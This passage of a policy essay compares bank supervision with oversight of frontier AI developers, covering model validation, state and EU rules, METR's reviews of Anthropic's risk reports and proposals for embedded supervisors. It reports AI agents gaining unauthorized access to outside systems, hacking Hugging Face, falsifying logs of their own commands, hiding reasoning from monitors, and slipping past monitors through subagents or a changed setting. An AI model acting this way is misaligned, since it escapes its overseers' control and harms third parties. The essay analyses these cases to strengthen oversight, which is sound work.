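| Recommendations that are wrong | 5% | 2% |
| Mistakes that the reviewer catches | 80% | 30% |
| Recommendations that the reviewer overrules | 4% | 0.6% |
| Wrong decisions that reach customers | 1% | 1.4% |

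Customers would receive 40 percent more wrong decisions, even though the bank's log would show that a person approved every decision and that the reviewer needed to overrule far fewer of them. To measure how well she catches mistakes, the bank could secretly add known ones to her queue and count how many she finds. An examiner could ask for the results of this test, since the approval log alone would not show how many mistakes she misses.

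The OCC itself relies on human review, disclosing in a footnote to the framework that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. If a bank made the same statement about thousands of loan decisions, an examiner would still need to know how carefully the human had read them.

Another risk arises when many banks rely on the same vendor. Even if each bank has a sound contract, a fallback plan and an accurate inventory entry, they may all need the same few alternative suppliers at once if the vendor's model fails. Similar mistakes in fraud detection could also expose many banks to the same criminals. The OCC suggests that banks include concentrations in their internal reports, but one bank's report can only show how much that bank depends on the vendor.

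Supervisors could see the wider pattern by combining many banks' AI inventories. A horizontal review would be a natural way to do this, though the Federal Reserve now restricts such reviews. Even with a complete count, supervisors would have to examine the vendor to learn whether its model is sound. The next section covers vendor examinations.

### How much existing tools can do

Examiners may not need new rules to deal with much of banks' use of generative AI. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools for making sure banks' AI systems operate safely. He made this argument in September, before the OCC published its framework. The OCC took a similar approach, building on established practices for governance, technology and model risk.

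This view has considerable support. Banks can monitor a language model continuously, as SR 11-7 called for with other models, and validate it when it changes instead of waiting for a scheduled date. Some institutions in ProSight's survey had no fixed schedule for validating their lowest-risk models, which ProSight took to mean they preferred to wait for a change.

If the bank in the seven-week example ran a full validation after every change, it would need about 30 weeks of validation work a year for a single system, compared with four for a yearly check. It could instead keep a set of test cases and run them whenever the vendor releases a new version. This could take a day, and the bank would run a full validation only if the results were worrying.

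With 400 test cases, a rise in the error rate from 4 to 8 percent would be fairly obvious, because the bank would expect about 32 mistakes instead of 16. But if the new version makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 uses, the bank has a 67 percent chance of seeing none in those 400 cases. It would need about 3,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A system used 20,000 times a week would make about 20 of these mistakes every week, so the bank also has to monitor live results. The monitoring component of the OCC's framework covers rare, harmful events as well as average performance.

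These methods work much better for vendor updates and prompt changes than for unlisted AI use by staff or shared dependence on a vendor. The ProSight results suggest that many banks don't use them yet, and examiners now have less power to require them. Under the new standard for findings, a missing AI test would often lead only to a nonbinding observation.

Banks also won't know to run their tests after a change if a vendor replaces its model without telling them. Contracts could require advance notice, but according to ProSight, they often don't specify what the vendor must do to support the bank's model-risk work. Banks have little leverage to demand better terms, because building their own systems can cost too much.

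## Periodic checks on the companies that build frontier AI

A bank can test how a vendor's language model handles loan applications, but it can't see how the vendor trained the model or what stronger models the vendor uses internally. No government conducts regularly scheduled examinations of the companies that train the most capable models, as governments do for banks. These companies instead face a few newer checks, some of which begin when a company releases a model, while others follow the calendar. The newest sets dates for hiring auditors but no date for the auditors to finish.

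### The checks and their timing

The government tests some models shortly before their public release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In August the leading developers and the White House agreed on a new voluntary framework for frontier models. The government has kept the framework's rules private, which has annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The large companies that agreed to it presumably know the rules, so the secrecy does little to stop them from preparing narrowly for the tests, and it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the tests are any good. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, a problem that cheema discusses in *Anthropic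 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

Some developers also publish risk reports on their own schedule. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its second in August 2026. The report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). For each way its models might cause a catastrophe, Anthropic makes a case for how large the danger is. The report covers the models Anthropic had on a particular date, including some unreleased ones.

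California's SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Every three months, they must send the same office a confidential summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. A developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule for this summary if it tells the office in writing. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz,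 2026).

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which several leading companies signed and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Under the code, a developer of the most advanced models sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report before putting a model on the EU market. In the report, the developer explains which risks it considered, what tests it ran and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

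Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million. A $1 million penalty in California would probably have little effect on the same company.

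The newest check is the White House accord, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026. On December 3 they agreed to deadlines for their commitments, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

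| Check | Trigger or interval | Record produced | Who reads it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government testing | Before a release, by agreement | Test results | Government testers | None; voluntary |
| Anthropic's risk reports | February and August 2026 so far | Risk report, partly redacted | The public; outside reviewers see more | None beyond criticism |
| California's SB 53 | Each release; every three months for internal use; after an incident | Transparency report, confidential summary, incident report | The public for the first, state officials for the others | Up to $1 million per violation |
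| EU AI Act and code | Before a release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | Model report | The Commission's AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; limits on sale |
| White House accord | Hire auditors by December 31, 2026; have standards by January 31, 2027 | Roadmap and internal standards; no set form for audits | A board committee at each company | None; voluntary |

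### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI models, has commented on several of Anthropic's reports. In October 2026 it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, which means an AI system acting on aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers, who described their work as "relatively lightweight", could read passages that the public could not, but for this review they did not test the models or the monitoring software.

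Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. Even an unused veto might make reviewers more cautious about what they write, though nothing in this case suggests that it did.

Anthropic had raised its own estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has several layers:

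- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly.
- The misaligned behavior that Anthropic already knows about would probably do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the scenarios that Anthropic considered.

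METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for confidently ruling out misalignment. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR's reasons matter more than its verdict because they weaken with each more capable AI model. Similarly, a bank's unvalidated model of losses on holiday-home loans is tolerable only while the bank has few such loans.

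The public version of Anthropic's report also left out some examples. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in one of Anthropic's layers of defense, and could not have known this until METR published its review two months later.

Testing controls directly can reveal more than reading about them. In an earlier project, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, playing an AI agent trying to avoid detection. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). METR concluded that current models would still find this very hard, because monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. This is reassuring only as long as monitors can see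 a model's planning.

METR had much better access for its next assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, published in November, but the public got less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, which makes it harder for readers to accept those conclusions on trust.

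METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How the five predictions hold up

Five predictions about banks follow from the incentives that known examination dates create, but nobody has systematically tested them on AI developers. Most of the evidence below comes from Anthropic because it publishes long reports and lets METR comment on them, and a company that disclosed less would look better on the same test.

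It is still an inference that companies work harder before a set date. A developer chooses its own release date, so it can delay a launch until the tests are complete, or run fewer tests because a competitor is about to launch. The accord's fixed deadlines are better places to look for a rush. Companies had 28 days to meet the first three commitments, and they can meet the commitment on auditors by signing a contract on the last day.

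Outside requests may prompt developers to look harder, though the evidence is a single case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 cybersecurity test transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the gap because an outsider was going to read the files, though it does not seem to have postponed the work on purpose.

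The evidence that AI companies direct their effort to records examiners can check is indirect. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that put the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development at "very low". METR agreed, but partly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic had cited a staff survey with too few respondents and insufficiently detailed answers, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

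So Anthropic had produced the record without enough evidence to support it, but this doesn't show that writing the report took time away from better safety work. The August report also fits the prediction poorly. Anthropic used it to raise two of its own risk ratings and disclose an embarrassing failure in its safeguards, which a company writing only to satisfy a reader would have had good reason to leave out.

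There is almost no evidence that cited findings displace uncited risks at AI developers, since nobody yet issues them findings with a deadline and a follow-up visit. Anthropic does revise its documents quickly. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and by March 3 it had a revised version to review. Correcting a report is usually much faster than fixing the weakness it describes, so if the accord's auditors produce lists of criticisms, developers may well start with the ones they can resolve by editing.

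Some evidence supports the prediction that companies will classify activities outside the examined category, although people disagree about what it means. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it manages risks from internal use, but the developer decides what to promise. Since the state can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, vague promises are safer than specific ones. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has accused Anthropic of writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. That may be true, and the main policy still exists, but Anthropic has the same incentive as a bank that describes a borderline model as a tool.

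A developer also sets its own danger thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since February. Outsiders can't easily compare two reports if the thresholds changed in between, though the new thresholds may be better, and a company should revise them as it learns about a new technology.

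*Fast changes between dates go unseen.* This point has the strongest evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is. The gap must have begun before the February report, so Anthropic missed it then too. The fourth cybersecurity incident went unnoticed for about seven months. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released while still unaware of the incident.

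Outside review added to the delay. The August report described the situation on July 15, and METR's misalignment review came out 97 days after that date. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so readers in October had to extrapolate to the models then in use. The review still had some value, because successive models have much in common and the company's monitoring changes more slowly than its models.

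### Models in use before anyone releases them

Tying a check to a model's release date assumes that the model becomes dangerous when the public gets it. That was a reasonable approximation when companies mostly trained models to sell, but it is much less reasonable when they use the models themselves for months to write software and do research.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff and outside researchers are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous and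 the companies have not published the tests, so it is hard to tell how serious the failures were. But some consequences are already public, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by unreleased models.

The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give human monitors a misleading explanation. If so, one of METR's reasons for confidence that monitors would catch a misbehaving model is getting weaker.

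Most of the checks in the table would start late or not at all for a model like this. Government testers normally see a model because its developer plans to release it. SB 53's transparency report is due on release, and the EU code's model report is due before a model goes on the market. The AI Act also generally exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

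Suppose that a developer begins using a new model internally on a random day and releases it five months later. Suppose also that a risk report comes out every six months, one month after the date it describes, and that the developer includes the model in every record it owes. The wait before anyone outside the company receives a record of the model would be:

| Type of check | Released after five months | Never released |
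|---|---|---|
| Report due on release | 5 months | No report |
| Summary every three months | 1.5 months on average, 3 at most | The same |
| Risk report every six months | 4 months on average, 7 at most | The same |

The quarterly summary required by SB 53 comes closest to a bank examination, because a developer can't avoid it by delaying a launch. But it covers only assessments the company has made, so its value depends on how thoroughly the company assessed the model and whether state officials can understand the summary.

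Checks at release could encourage a developer that expects a difficult review to postpone the release and keep using a risky model internally for research, much as a bank can avoid validation by leaving a system off its model inventory. This is an inference, and commercial incentives mostly discourage such delays, because developers earn money by selling access to their models and a long delay lets competitors catch up. The employees who want to keep models internal also seem to be worried about safety rather than paperwork. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

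Some checks reach unreleased models. Anthropic's August report covered Model 2, an internal-only system that was slightly more capable overall than the best model the company had released. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the public learned of Model 2 from that report. The August report also describes a review that takes place before Anthropic uses a model internally. This is the right time for a check, although the company carries it out itself.

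METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. All four took part voluntarily. After this pilot, METR judged periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than checks on a single model when it goes public. For internal models, a fixed calendar therefore improves on what most of the rules now require, though it has all the drawbacks of a fixed examination date.

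In its conclusions about the August report, METR judged the risk low for the models of July 15, mainly because of what those models could not do. Those conclusions don't establish how dangerous the unreleased models of November are. If the newer models are as capable as the employees say, someone will have to argue again that the risk is low, relying more on safeguards that METR found unconvincing.

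### Where the comparison with banks fails

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators a permanent place inside their companies, and cited the supervisors who work alongside bank employees as a precedent. Gyges (2026) quotes the passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and rejects the comparison. Some differences between bank supervision and AI evaluation limit what we can predict about AI from bank examinations.

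The most basic difference from bank examinations is that nobody agrees on how to measure an AI model's safety. Bank examiners argue about whether a capital ratio is accurate or high enough, but they know what it is supposed to measure, and they eventually see whether loans are repaid. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that the model was trained to do well on it. Cotra also argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. Anthropic itself thought the evidence behind the change in its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" could still have supported "very low".

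A bank examiner can check a default model against last year's defaults, but an AI auditor who checks whether a company followed its own policy may learn very little about whether the policy works. Cotra would prefer outside investigators to spend less time verifying companies' claims and more time producing new evidence, and to publish as much of it as they can. Publication would also let scientists judge the evaluators, but detailed evidence about one company's methods could help its competitors build more powerful models sooner.

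There are also very few companies to compare. Six signed the White House accord, while the OCC alone supervises hundreds of institutions. Rezende and Wu's study needed many similar banks, so a study like it is impossible with six companies that differ in size, products and methods. If one of them had a serious accident after its auditor approved its controls, researchers could not easily tell whether the auditor was careless or the company unlucky. But a competent supervisor could get to know all six companies well, which the OCC could never do with every bank.

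The record of past findings on AI developers is short. METR's review of a pilot report by Anthropic (METR, 2025) dates from October 2025, little more than a year before the accord's deadlines. There is no equivalent for AI developers of GAO's five years of data on bank findings, so an auditor can't yet say which early weaknesses usually lead to trouble. Bank supervisors learned some of this from bank failures.

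Much of the system is voluntary. A bank can't refuse an OCC examination or veto the examiner's report, but METR's access depends on agreements with the companies it evaluates. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has, and thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of them. These are problems for an auditor, but they don't show that METR's judgments are lenient. It called one of Anthropic's reports inadequate and found a mistake in another's evidence.

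Legal duties in California and the EU go further, although the strongest penalties apply to models that reach the European market. The White House task force that agreed the accord's dates is not much like a supervisor either. Its tasks include preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The AI companies will hire their own auditors, as public companies do, but the accord's auditors will start without the established standards and regulatory inspections that apply to financial auditors.

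## Proposals for supervising AI developers continuously

Some researchers and advocates want more than the audits in the White House accord. They would prefer that supervisors monitor each AI company all year, as bank supervisors do with the largest banks. A company would then have no single date or fixed list of documents to prepare for.

It would probably not help for regulators to respond to fast-changing AI by demanding more documentation. In *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, Juneja and Sane (2026) expect that banks would then choose the AI that is easiest to document over the AI that suits them best, or put off using AI altogether.

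### Power to look and power to act

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as combining information with discretion. Supervisors can read internal documents, watch meetings and interview employees at every level, then choose a response, from informal advice to formal enforcement.

For AI, Wills would start with a law that bans certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. At first the supervisors would mostly collect reports and share good safety practices between companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment, require changes to the system or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's license. They would also learn about models that a company uses only internally, which most existing checks miss.

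Wills favors giving supervisors discretion because the worst risks from AI are still speculative, so detailed rules written now might soon be out of date. But companies may not know what the supervisor wants, and officials may act arbitrarily. In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he accepts that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify the discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. The last condition is the hardest to establish for frontier AI while nobody agrees on how to measure a model's safety.

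Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give officials less discretion. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* calls for binding federal safety standards and a standing team of examiners modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The government could halt a dangerous activity in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. ARI says the Trump administration already prevents releases regularly, using criteria it has not specified. If so, officials already exercise discretion over AI companies without the legal limits that either proposal would add.

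Companies could also accept supervision by contract while legislators work on a law. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) supports this as a start and suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers insist on it. But a company facing an order to stop years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, so the paper concludes that lasting oversight needs a statute.

### A team for each company

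Michael Bennett's essay on the forum LessWrong builds on Wills's work and explains what "dedicated continuous supervision" would involve. Large banks send their supervisors some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly, and supervisors spend most of their time reading them. They also make unscheduled inquiries, meet managers regularly and occasionally examine one subject in depth. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important US banks.

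Bennett thinks the same supervisors should study one company long enough to understand its technology and culture, and should be able to ask a manager, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" In Bennett's view, this matters more than whether they work inside the company, which gets too much attention. The OCC stations staff at large banks, while British regulators tend not to.

Bennett says that only finance and nuclear power have this kind of supervision, and argues that frontier AI qualifies for the same reasons. The companies are complex and change quickly, an accident could do extreme damage, and only three to six US companies work at the frontier, so a government could afford a team for each. He also argues that companies find it easier to game predictable reports than open-ended questions, though he is unsure whether AI companies are especially prone to gaming. He warns that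 politics may explain why nuclear power and finance have such intensive supervision.

His plan would begin with the developer's own process for managing risk, with deeper investigations where something looked wrong. Bank supervisors work similarly, and critics blame this approach for the supervisors' slow response to Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses. An AI supervisor has more reason to start with process, since AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio to check, but the deeper investigations would then have to happen fairly often.

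A voluntary version already exists on a small scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that independent evaluators work continuously inside each developer, with the same access as employees who do similar risk work, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. The evaluators could take serious concerns to the company's board but, unlike Wills's supervisors, could not delay a deployment.

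### Three levels of scrutiny

Even under continuous supervision, supervisors can't examine everything closely all the time. Hsu, the former acting head of the OCC, writes in a 2025 essay for the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre that a bank examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. With a dozen people on each examination, a team of 20 working 48 weeks a year could complete only about 7 to 13 a year, even if it did nothing else.

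Hsu proposes three levels of effort for banks:

- Automated monitoring would cover checklist items and required documents.
- Continuous monitoring by people would draw on the bank's risk reports and the work of its internal auditors.
- Full examinations would be for higher-risk matters, such as a bank that looks very different from its peers.

He would also stop setting priorities once a year, because most carry over from the year before. An examiner who could change the plan mid-year would have less reason to postpone a new concern until the next cycle.

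Automating the checklist would free people for harder work, but simple software would be no better than a rushed examiner at spotting a validation report that lacks substance. Automation is more useful for records that computers create as a by-product of the work, such as a log of each AI agent's permissions.

Tarullo proposes giving AI a larger role in bank supervision. An agency would build its own model and give it access to banks' financial data, confidential supervisory files and private market commentary. The model would flag anomalies, and human supervisors would have to investigate each one and record their conclusion. Their superiors would then record whether they accepted that conclusion. Examiners can be reluctant to raise concerns that their leaders haven't endorsed because doing so might hurt their careers, and Tarullo mainly hopes that using a model would get around this.

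The written record may be worth more than the extra warnings. A Federal Reserve model had indicated a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank, but nobody followed up, and Tarullo could not find out why from the public record. He admits that his proposal is speculative and would begin as an addition to ordinary examinations.

An agency that supervised AI developers this way would have an extra difficulty, because it might have to rent its model from one of them. Current models can also be poor investigators. In July and August 2026, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the groups had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

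### One wider permission, four kinds of check

Suppose reviewers finish examining a developer on March 1 and plan to return on September 1. On May 1 a manager lets an internal coding agent start its own training runs so it can keep working overnight. On June 10 the agent uses another team's password to start a run that nobody asked for. At the scheduled review, the reviewers would discover the wider permission four months after the manager granted it and almost three months after the agent used the password.

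Supervisors could add four kinds of check:

| Check | What it would catch | Main cost | What it would miss | When it would reveal the new permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visits | Controls that slip between scheduled reviews | Staff and secure access at short notice | Harm that comes before the visit | On a random date |
| Reviews after a change | Risky changes that the developer reports | Sorting important changes from trivial ones | Changes that nobody reports | Early May |
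| Incident reports | Harm that the developer notices and considers reportable | Little until something goes wrong | Near misses and undetected harm | After June 10, if ever |
| Direct testing | What the agent can actually do | Weeks of expert work, and some risk to live systems | Anything testers don't try, and later changes | At the next test |

*Unannounced visits.* If visits were random but as frequent as the scheduled reviews, the chance of one would be about one in five before June 10 and about one in two before September 1. Surprise helps most when a company could quickly tidy up before a scheduled visit, for example by withdrawing an agent's permission, which a manager can do in a minute. But Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders may need vetting, special laptops and an escort, which are hard to arrange without warning. Evaluators who already work in the building could make unannounced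 checks much more easily.

Charnock and colleagues list changes to agents' permissions among the events that could prompt a new review. ARI would require developers to report material changes in how they automate AI research within four business days. Letting an agent start its own training runs would probably count as a material change, so the supervisor would hear about it a month before the misuse. But the manager would first have to recognize the change as material, and might see it as a small convenience. A clearer trigger would be any new access to training computers, passwords or the files that contain a model, regardless of how important the manager thought it was.

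*Incident reports.* There would be nothing to report before June 10, and a training run that harmed nobody might not qualify even then. Experience in Europe shows how much depends on the definition of an incident. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but not about an incident involving the software library RubyGems. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the law is unclear about what companies must report. Incident reports are still worth having because they take so little effort, and ARI would let them prompt a special examination, as a whistleblower's complaint could.

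*Direct testing.* A test in March would correctly have found that the agent could not start training runs, but that result would be out of date by May. A new test in May could also find that the agent could reach another team's password, which is missing from the permission records. METR's pilot at Anthropic found faults of this kind. Changing one setting made an agent's activity appear to come from somewhere else, so the monitors ignored it. The monitors also missed the work of "subagents", the helpers to which an agent delegates tasks. Anthropic fixed the subagent fault within 24 hours of hearing about it.

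The pilot took one person three weeks and covered only part of one company's monitoring. The Hugging Face investigation was planned for two days on site but took six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has tried an embedded assessment of agents' permissions and security controls, so its cost is uncertain.

These checks would work best together, at different levels of effort. Software could watch the permission log and flag the new access on May 1. A supervisor who knows the company could call the manager the next day and ask why the agent needs it. If the answer was unconvincing, testers could spend a few days trying to misuse the permission. They would have a fair chance of finding the exposed password before June 10. Very few changes would need a full examination.

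### When the company supplies the evidence

This arrangement depends on a log that the company keeps. Bennett concedes that even a large team of supervisors can't read everything and must rely on summaries the company prepares, and that employees can always discuss something awkward in person. He argues that every other kind of regulation has the same problem and gives regulators less access to information. This is a good argument for choosing supervision over the alternatives, but it doesn't show that supervisors would see enough.

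Charnock and colleagues suggest comparing documents, interviews with staff, and the systems themselves. A company could still mislead evaluators, but it would have to keep its story consistent across all three. They also propose that developers grant requests for relevant information by default and explain any refusal.

An AI company's records may be wrong even if the company is honest. In the Hugging Face case, about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of technical interruptions. The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own commands, which affected roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research reviewed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that training may encourage agents to get around monitoring in pursuit of their goals, even if the regulator does the monitoring. A bank's mortgage model doesn't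 alter its own validation records, even when its results are badly wrong. Supervisors of AI companies would therefore need some logs that the agents can't alter, and would also need to run their own tests.

### Expertise and cost

Providing a team of 20 for each of the six companies in the White House accord would take 120 people. At an assumed $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $60 million a year. ARI's rules would cover only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training, so six covered companies would spend at least $600 million a year between them. Bennett notes that financial regulators commonly charge such costs to the companies they supervise, and a fee of this size would be affordable.

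Finding 120 qualified people would be much harder. Wills doubts that governments will match the industry's salaries but hopes that public service and real authority will attract some talented people. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluation groups to have to move staff from other safety work, at least at first. AI tools could help a small team do more, but Hsu argues in *The New AI Jobs in Supervision* that agencies will need new specialists to build those tools, adapt them to the agency's work and make sure people can trust them.

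After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve created a program for the most important banks that combined dedicated teams with economists and market specialists. Tarullo thinks it was better placed than ordinary supervision to notice new risks, but he doubts that it could realistically be extended to thousands of banks because of the cost. That problem largely disappears with only six AI companies to supervise. Some of the program's staff also told him that it had become rigid over time, and supervising fewer companies would not prevent that.

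### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when officials serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. Bennett accepts that supervision makes it more likely. Supervisors may hope for a better-paid job at the company, or come to share its staff's views after years of daily contact. They also have wide discretion and do much of their work in secret.

Wills's remedies, which Bennett quotes, come mostly from banking and nuclear power. They include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions. Rotation has drawbacks, as the New York Fed's hurried change of team at JPMorgan showed. A long waiting period could also discourage applicants in a field with so few experts.

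Tarullo doubts that supervisors' hopes of getting bank jobs explain much of the weak supervision. Banks presumably want to hire rigorous people, and a 2014 study by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi concluded that banks hire supervisors mainly for their expertise. He worries more about pressure from an agency's own leaders, who can tell staff to go easier on companies without changing any published rule.

That pressure may be growing. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the legal protection that had kept presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the decision to apply to most other independent agencies, which would probably include a new AI supervisor. If the president could dismiss the supervisor's head at will, rotating the examiners would do little to protect its independence. ARI's minimum standards would help more, because a court or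 a journalist could at least compare the agency's decisions with a published rule.

### Continuously supervised banks have failed too

The most awkward fact for supporters of these proposals is that JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both had dedicated supervisory teams when things went wrong. Supporters can reply that supervision usually works better. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a conference presentation on recent research, reports that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail. Supervisors' ratings reflect public data but also add information that outsiders lack, and they add more when examiners work on site or nearby. This supports placing supervisors at or near AI developers, although the research is about banks, where supervisors have many past failures to learn from.

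Placing supervisors closer to the bank would not have been enough in either case, because they already had the warnings. The OCC had JPMorgan's notice of the new risk model, and Federal Reserve staff had recorded Silicon Valley Bank's breach of its interest-rate limit. An AI supervisor could just as easily receive notice of the agent's new permission in early May and file it without reading it.

More data would make this more likely unless someone had a duty to respond. Tarullo suggests a formal process for raising concerns, with named officials and deadlines for their decisions. In the example, one supervisor might have five working days to approve the new permission, question it or order a test, and would have to write down why. The deadline would require her to decide before June 10, although she could still make the wrong choice.
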